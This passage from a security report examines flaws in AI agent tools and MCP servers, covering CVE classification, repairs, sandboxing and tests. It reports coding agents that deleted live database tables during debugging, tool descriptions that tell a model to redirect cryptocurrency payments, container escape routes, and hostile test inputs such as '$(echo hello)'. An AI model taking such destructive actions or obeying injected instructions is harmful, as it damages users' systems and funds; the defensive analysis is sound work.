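The official classes contribute to this overlap. Cisco reports that version 4.15 of the CWE system added to CWE-77, the general class for command injection, an example in which an attacker manipulates an AI's output. A numbering authority could therefore reasonably classify such an attack under either CWE-77 or CWE-1427. To find all prompt-level flaws, a researcher has to look at what each record describes. Perhaps for this reason, *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used a group of AI agents to sort records from 2021 to 2025.

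### Is this becoming more common?

Numbering authorities published all ten records in the table between May and October 2026, so more than half of the class is less than a year old. Large vendors such as GitLab, Amazon and Microsoft now assign these CVEs for their own products. GitLab's October disclosure is particularly encouraging, because an employee found the flaw and the company still published it.

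Part of the increase may come from authorities learning to use a new label. The numbers also remain tiny compared with the 7,637 CVE records that GCVE's scorecards show from GitHub alone in about six months.

More AI organizations may soon join the CVE programme. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that funds the programme, wants companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to be better represented. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has become a CVE numbering authority as part of its work on AI agents, although TechInformed's *CSA pulls AI agents into cyber controls* describes its initial scope as narrow.

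The CVE Program's six-month *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets participating AI labs assign CVEs to flaws they discover in other suppliers' software. If the supplier is itself a numbering authority, the lab must leave the decision to the supplier. Otherwise, the lab must contact the supplier and can publish a CVE after 72 hours if nobody else has done so.

The pilot will probably widen the gap in CVEs and patches between tool code and prompts. Labs have to provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding, and identify the affected product by a repository or download. They should also give a range of affected versions and propose a fix where feasible. A command injection in an MCP server meets these conditions easily, but a hostile prompt that works on some models often won't. AI labs are also likely to find a great many flaws in ordinary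 code.

Small projects could still benefit, because labs can record prompt-level flaws that the developers would never have reported. But the pilot leaves the existing rules in place and adds no requirement for a lab that pays a bounty for a prompt-level flaw in its own agent, so a case like Guan's could happen again.

### Which explanations fit the evidence?

The best-supported explanation is that a flaw in tool code usually has a clear fix and an identifiable owner who can make it. The same is true of most prompt-level flaws that received CVEs. GitLab, Theia and nnU-Net each had a developer who could change how the software builds a prompt and release a new version. This also explains why prompts and tool descriptions receive fewer patches, since nobody can release a patch for a model's general tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads.

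Vendors' decisions also matter. Guan's three cases show that serious flaws can go unrecorded even after a vendor has confirmed them, but not how often this happens. The effect of search tools is easier to see in the CVE counts, because a single project that looked only for flaws in tool code produced more than three times as many CVEs as the entire prompt injection class.

The CVE rules allow CVEs for many prompt-level flaws in applications, so they explain less about why prompts receive fewer CVEs than NVIDIA's article might suggest. They explain more about tool descriptions, where the text is often either deliberately malicious or harmless by itself. Poor reproducibility makes some reports harder to accept. The high severity scores of tool code flaws are a weak explanation, since prompt-level flaws can score as high.

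Tool code may also contain more separate flaws, particularly in thin MCP servers. Nobody has yet searched prompts and tool code in the same products with equal effort, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Why a count of CVEs doesn't measure risk

A CVE gives a flaw a shared identifier. It doesn't measure how many people use the product, how easily an attacker can reach it or whether anyone has tried. Several speakers at the CVE Program's forum made this point and noted that the number of published flaws is growing much faster than the number that attackers use. CISA had assessed nine of the ten flaws in the table for signs of exploitation. It listed none for eight and a public demonstration for the ninth, in nnU-Net.

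A company can also face a serious risk without a flaw in any single product. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes a team of three developers who had turned off the approval step in their coding agents because it slowed them down. Their computers held credentials for the company's live databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted tables from these databases. Both were temporary tables that the developers had meant to rebuild, so the company lost nothing, but no control would have stopped the agents from deleting an important one.

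Every component worked as documented, so there was no faulty version to name in a CVE. The CVE rules also generally exclude well-documented settings that an authorized user has changed. Salomon and colleagues, who work for a security company, propose a separate kind of record for such cases, called an agentic posture vulnerability. It would describe what an agent can reach, what the agent is supposed to do and which control is missing. The record would stay open until the company changes the set-up or formally accepts the risk.

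Salomon and colleagues base their account on one anonymous example and do not estimate how common such set-ups are. They also cite two ordinary flaws in the same controls that did receive CVEs, one in Claude Code's approval step (CVE-2025-55284) and one in the permission checks of the Zed code editor (CVE-2025-55012), and updates have fixed both. For the team with the database credentials, they recommend read-only access by default and separate approval before an agent changes a live database.

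## How are these flaws fixed, and do the fixes hold?

Developers can most reliably fix a taint-style flaw at the sink, because every value passes through it, whether from a model, a user or a network client. They can also limit the damage a flawed tool can do, or try to keep the model from sending hostile values. Many published fixes have worked, but some closed only one of several routes to the same sink.

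### Repairs at the sink

The best repair for `lookup_host` is to stop running `nslookup`, because Python can look up addresses itself:

```python
import socket

def lookup_host(host: str) -> list[str]:
    """Look up the network addresses of a host name."""
    found = socket.getaddrinfo(host, None)
    return sorted({entry[4][0] for entry in found})
```

This version doesn't start a program, so semicolons and leading hyphens have no special meaning. It fails on `example.com; echo INJECTED` and `-version` because no such hosts exist.

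However, a library function can lack a check that the program it replaces would have made. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic repaired the `git_add` tool by switching from a library function to Git itself, which refuses files outside the repository. The developer of such a tool then has to make sure that Git can't parse a file name as an option.

Some jobs are still best left to an existing program. On a large project, `grep`, which prints the lines that contain a given text, is much faster than a loop in Python. An unsafe search tool might look like this:

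```python
def search_code(text: str, folder: str) -> str:
    command = f'grep -rnF "{text}" {folder}'
    result = subprocess.run(
        command, shell=True, capture_output=True, text=True
    )
    return result.stdout
```

The server runs in the project's main folder, and the model supplies a text and the name of a subfolder, such as `src`. A safe version is only slightly longer:

```python
FOLDERS = {
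    "src": "/data/project/src",
    "docs": "/data/project/docs",
}

def search_code(text: str, folder: str) -> str:
    if folder not in FOLDERS:
        raise ValueError("unknown folder")
    result = subprocess.run(
        ["grep", "-rnF", "--", text, FOLDERS[folder]],
        capture_output=True, text=True, timeout=10,
    )
    return result.stdout
```

The list of arguments removes the shell, so a search for `$(echo hello)` finds those exact characters instead of lines containing `hello`.

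The double hyphen prevents argument injection. Without it, `grep` would read a search for `-v` as the option to print lines that don't match, and would take the folder's path as the text to look for. With no folder specified, the common GNU version of `grep` searches the folder it runs in, so the tool would return almost every line of the project, including any passwords in its configuration files. Some programs don't support the double hyphen or, like `git diff`, give it another meaning, so a developer has to check the manual.

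The table of folders restricts the second argument to listed values. The model picks a name and the developer's code supplies the path, so `../other-project` is an unknown name. This check is very hard to bypass, but it suits only arguments with a few valid values. The time limit stops a search that would otherwise run for minutes.

Escaping is the last resort. A tool may need it to run a command on another machine through SSH, the standard program for remote logins, because SSH passes a single line of text to the other machine's shell:

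```python
command = "wc -l -- " + shlex.quote(name)
subprocess.run(["ssh", "build-server", command])
```

Here `shlex.quote` makes the remote shell treat the whole name as one piece of text. The developer has to remember to call it on every value, and it works only for Unix shells, so this code could be unsafe if the remote machine used PowerShell.

Filters meant to recognise dangerous commands by their text have often failed, as Suwansathit and colleagues found in OpenClaw. They also advise operators to disable unused risky tools, such as those that delete files.

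### Limiting the damage

A developer may overlook a flaw, so a tool should have only the access its job requires. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, recommends isolating each tool with the operating system's security features and denying it access to files and internal networks it doesn't need. It also recommends sending outgoing connections through a proxy that permits only specific addresses. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) adds limits on processor time, memory and disk space, and warns against letting a server inherit the host machine's credentials.

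One way to apply these limits is a container, an isolated environment with its own files and network settings. With Docker, a widely used program for running containers, a user could start the search server like this:

```sh
docker run --rm -i \
  --read-only \
  --network none \
  --cap-drop ALL \
  --user 1000:1000 \
  -v /home/ada/project:/data/project:ro \
  search-server
```

The container's files are read-only, it has no network connection, and the server runs without administrator powers. The `-v` line gives the container the project folder, also read-only. If `search_code` still had its original flaw, an injected command could read the project but could not change it, contact another machine or open Ada's private keys. The command's output would still go back to the model, and an attacker who controls the model could have another tool send that output elsewhere.

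Few users will write such a command for every server. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a language model to read a server's code and list the permissions the server needs, much as an Android app declares that it uses the camera. It then runs the server in a container with only those permissions. To test the model, two of the researchers decided by hand which of 17 permissions each of 48 popular servers needed. The model's lists matched 787 of these 816 decisions. In 23 of the 29 mismatches, the model had left out a permission, which would break a feature but not weaken the protection.

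The researchers also sent generated lists to the maintainers of 96 servers, about three quarters of whom never replied. The headline accuracy of 80.9% is based only on the few who gave a verdict, of whom about 17 accepted the list and four rejected it.

In one experiment, a malicious server stole a private SSH key when it ran without restrictions. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it, and with restricted file access, it couldn't read the key. Running the server in a container added a few hundred milliseconds at startup and less than a millisecond to each later operation, so speed is a poor reason not to use one.

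Containers didn't stop every attack. SQL injection still worked on one test server because the server needed access to its database. Another server's tool description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made with a different tool, and no permission rule blocked this. Bühler and colleagues' approach also depends on Docker having no flaw that lets a program escape its container.

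Huang and colleagues tested a sandbox, here a set of restrictions enforced by macOS, on tools with file access flaws. They placed a fake credential outside the folders each tool needed. They confirmed 150 flaws for which an attack returned the credential without the sandbox but failed inside it, while a normal call inside the sandbox still worked. They concluded that isolation reliably enforces limits on file access without disrupting legitimate use.

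The experiment shows that a sandbox can block attacks on many real flaws even when nobody has repaired the code. Its 150 cases can't show how often a sandbox fails, because a flaw counted as confirmed only if the sandbox stopped the attack. One successful normal call also doesn't prove that all of a tool's features still work.

A user can easily undo a container's protection. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes servers that escape by writing a script to a shared folder on the host. It also warns against giving a container access to Docker's control socket, which programs use to send Docker commands, because the server could then start a new container with access to the entire machine. Even an ordinary coding tool needs write access to the project, and could add a Git setting there that starts a program the next time the user runs Git outside the container.

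Asking the user to approve each tool call does not replace these limits. Huang and colleagues point out that the user approves the call as the client displays it, but the server process still has all of the user's file permissions.

### How long do repairs take?

By the end of their study, maintainers had repaired 41 of the 53 flaws that Shi and colleagues recorded in MCP servers, on average 37.3 days after the first public report. Maintainers replied to nine of the other reports without repairing the flaw, and ignored only three. These 12 flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days when the study ended, so their final exposure will be longer. Maintainers treated 33 of the 53 reports as a high priority.

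The average repair changed 203.6 lines of code in 5.5 functions and 3.3 files, though a few lines were enough to protect `git_diff`. A few very large changes may have raised the average, and developers often include tests or unrelated work in the same change, so the figure is a poor guide to how hard a typical flaw is to fix.

| Type of repair | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safer implementation, such as a different function | 19 | 46.3% |
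| Sanitising, which means checking or cleaning the value | 17 | 41.5% |
| Removing the feature | 3 | 7.3% |
| Isolating the tool | 2 | 4.9% |

Four of the 41 repaired flaws (9.8%) were still exploitable. With so few cases, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 23%. Including the 12 unrepaired flaws, an attacker could still exploit 16 of the 53 (30%).

Shi and colleagues don't report which types of repair failed. The Markdownify patch, which checked an address but not where it led, suggests that sanitising is the riskier choice. Huang and colleagues' results also suggest this, since 38 of their 150 flawed tools already had an explicit check in the code, which the attack bypassed.

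### A fix that left another route open

A repair can also be correct but incomplete. *Beyond the Patch* (Garware, 2026) examines such a case in PraisonAI, a framework for building agents. PraisonAI can load extra tools from a file named `tools.py` in the folder where it runs. Loading a Python file runs its code, so an attacker who controlled that file could run any code (CVE-2026-40287).

After PraisonAI's developers added a check to two parts of the program, those parts loaded the file only if an operator had turned this feature on. But the developers missed another function, which lets a template replace some of the agent's tools and loaded the same file without the check.

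Garware tested both routes with a harmless file that only left a marker when it ran:

| PraisonAI version | Original route | Template route |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5.139 | file ran | file ran |
| 4.6.31 | blocked | file ran |
| 4.6.32 | blocked | blocked |

A developer who repeated only the original attack on version 4.6.31 would have concluded the flaw was gone. The second route later received its own identifier, CVE-2026-44334. Another route was publicly documented but still unpatched when Garware wrote in November 2026.

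The listed version numbers were also unreliable. Version 4.5.139 was supposed to contain the first fix, but Garware found no check in the published package until 4.5.140. CrewAI, another agent framework, had a similar problem with CVE-2026-37007, a flaw that let its file-writing tool write outside its folder. The official record names no fixed version, and some databases treated every release after 1.10.2rc1 as safe. But 1.11.0 was still vulnerable, and 1.11.1 was the first tested release that wasn't. A security scanner that relied on those databases would have missed the flaw in 1.11.0.

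Other fixes held. Langroid, also a framework for building agents, had three flaws, and Garware's attacks worked on the last affected version of each but not on the next release:

- Its file tools could read and write outside their folder until version 0.64.0 (CVE-2026-50181).
- In a setting meant for trusted input, expressions passed to `eval` could reach Python's built-in functions until 0.65.2 (CVE-2026-54769). Earlier fixes had covered only the default setting.
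- An attacker could forge the sender of a tool call until 0.65.3 (CVE-2026-54771).

For the second and third flaws, Garware also sent the attack through Langroid's normal message handling and got the same results. A file-reading flaw in the agent framework Agno (CVE-2026-76832) was also gone in the fixed version, 2.3.24.

These cases don't show how common incomplete fixes are. Garware chose them by hand, partly because they were easy to reconstruct, and looked for a second route only in PraisonAI. In the other cases, the tests used different inputs on the route the developers had already fixed, so another function could still be unsafe.

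### Testing a fix before and after

Garware's method needs the last vulnerable version, the first fixed version and a harmless way to detect the flaw. It also needs a control, a legitimate call that should succeed in both versions. Without one, a tool that fails on every input would look fixed.

A developer could test `search_code` in the same way. Suppose a test project contains one file, in the folder `src`, with the single line `hello`:

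```python
def check(search, hostile: str) -> str:
    if "hello" not in search("hello", "src"):
        return "inconclusive"
    if "hello" in search(hostile, "src"):
        return "violation"
    return "no violation observed"
```

The first search is the control. The second uses a hostile value that should find nothing, because the file contains neither `$(echo hello)` nor `-v`. If `hello` comes back anyway, the shell or `grep` has treated the value as an instruction. On a system with GNU `grep`, the results are:

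| Version of `search_code` | `$(echo hello)` | `-v` |
|---|---|---|
| Original | violation | violation |
| List of arguments, no double hyphen | no violation observed | violation |
| Final | no violation observed | no violation observed |

The middle version passes a test of the original attack but is still vulnerable to argument injection. A developer should therefore test several kinds of hostile value, and repeat the test for every function that reaches the same sink. The last result is worded as "no violation observed" because a different value might still succeed.

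The test can also be faulty. In one of Garware's trials, a marker file left over from an earlier run caused a false alarm, so the final PraisonAI test writes a new random value each time. Garware also broke this test on purpose, for example by making the control fail, and it never wrongly reported that the flaw was gone.

The same caution applies to patches written by AI. *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* (2026) collected 221 MCP faults that developers had fixed and built a benchmark for automated repair. It warns that a patch can pass an incomplete set of tests without restoring the correct behaviour.

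### Can better tool descriptions replace a repair?

Shi and colleagues propose changing what the model reads instead of the tool's code. Their system, SpellSmith, uses a tool's name, description and schema to estimate which operations and arguments could be dangerous. It then adds this information to the description, along with rules about which calls to refuse. For Markdownify's web page tool, the new description might include a warning that the address could come from an attacker and a rule to reject private addresses. Before each call, SpellSmith also prompts the model to reconsider whether the request and its arguments are safe.

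The researchers tested this with GPT-4o and their 792 malicious prompts. They also tried a general warning about taint-style flaws and a warning about the wrong type of flaw. The table lists the share of attempts that succeeded.

| | No warning | General warning | Wrong warning | SpellSmith's warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls the tool directly | 56.61% | 21.63% | 9.89% | 6.69% |
| Model reconsiders first | 2.19% | 0.67% | 0.17% | 0.04% |

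With both parts of SpellSmith, an attack succeeded at least once for one of the 792 prompts (0.13%). Most of the improvement came from asking the model to reconsider, which reduced the success rate to 2.19% without changing the descriptions.

The wrong warning worked almost as well as the correct one, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from making the model more cautious in general rather than from describing a particular flaw. That caution may also make it refuse legitimate calls, such as a search for `$(date)`. Shi and colleagues measured only successful attacks, so their results don't show how much useful work SpellSmith would prevent.

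SpellSmith might add less protection to a current model than to GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. The prompts in the experiment also came from the user, so it doesn't show how well SpellSmith works against instructions hidden in a web page or bug report.

SpellSmith can't match a code repair for the tool as a whole, because a network client can bypass the model and SpellSmith with it, although Shi and colleagues present it as comparable and less work. It is more useful as a temporary measure, for example during the weeks before a maintainer releases a fix, or for a server whose code the user can't change. It adds an extra model step to each call.

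### What could the protocol enforce for every tool?

Many developers have made the same mistakes independently, so a shared fix in MCP or its SDKs is appealing. He et al. argue that the MCP specification leaves input validation largely undefined, so each developer handles it differently. They want the specification to require limits on the length and characters of arguments, a login for networked servers, and permissions that deny access by default.

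The current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs, as did the November 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025), but neither defines validation. According to MCP documentation quoted by the NSA, the protocol can't enforce its security principles.

A more detailed rule would be hard to write. A general ban on semicolons and dollar signs would break `search_code`, while a rule that allowed exceptions would again leave the decision to the developer. The protocol also governs only the messages between client and server, so it can't control whether the server passes an argument to a shell or to a safe library function.

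An SDK can do more when its own code performs the risky operation. The official TypeScript SDK, which handles network connections for many servers, left protection against DNS rebinding off by default until version 1.24.0 (CVE-2025-66414). According to He and colleagues, projects received the protection when they updated the SDK.

File access is harder to protect this way, because a tool usually opens files itself. Huang and colleagues suggest that SDKs include a function that checks whether a path stays inside a permitted folder. They note that the TypeScript SDK has no such function, so developers write their own checks and often get them wrong. A tested function would help those developers, but not the many who don't check paths at all.

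They also propose a new field, `fs_scope`, in which each tool would declare the files it needs. For the search tool, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "search_code",
  "fs_scope": {
    "read": ["/data/project"],
    "write": []
  }
}
```

The client could show the user what access the server declares and then have the operating system enforce those limits. Enforcement is essential because a malicious server could declare anything. Under MCP, clients are already meant to distrust a server's description of its tools' behaviour unless they trust the server. However, one server process often runs several tools, and a sandbox normally applies the same restrictions to the whole process. If one tool needs to write files, an attacker who exploits a flaw in another could use the same permission unless the developer separates the tools.

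OX Security made different proposals for the commands that launch local servers. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, lists four: launching only what a manifest declares, blocking risky programs by default, requiring developers to opt in before using changeable arguments, and having marketplaces demand signed manifests. Anthropic declined all four, according to the post. These measures could prevent some launch-command flaws, but they wouldn't affect a server that starts normally and then mishandles a tool argument.

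The main argument against new requirements is that they would make the protocol larger and could break existing software. The Agentic AI Foundation said the July 2026 revision was meant to make the core protocol smaller and clearer. Akamai objects that the revision leaves developers entirely responsible for building critical security boundaries, though it credits the revision with removing several older risks.

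Optional rules would avoid the compatibility problem but might achieve little. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) found that official SDKs do not implement some of the protocol's existing optional clauses, so agents built on them lack the corresponding protections. It recommends a small, explicit set of security requirements instead. It also presents a program that checks SDKs against the specification, which the MCP community is considering making part of the standard development process.

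The case for mandatory protection is strongest for operations that the SDK or client performs itself, such as accepting network connections and launching local servers. A client could start every local server in a sandbox unless the user gave the server more access. This would limit the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet, and AgentBound's measurements suggest that users would barely notice the delay. Some servers would stop working until someone corrected their permissions, and maintainers may be slow to help, judging by how few answered Bühler and colleagues. The client doesn't control the machine that a remote server runs on, so the company that runs the server would have to set up the sandbox.
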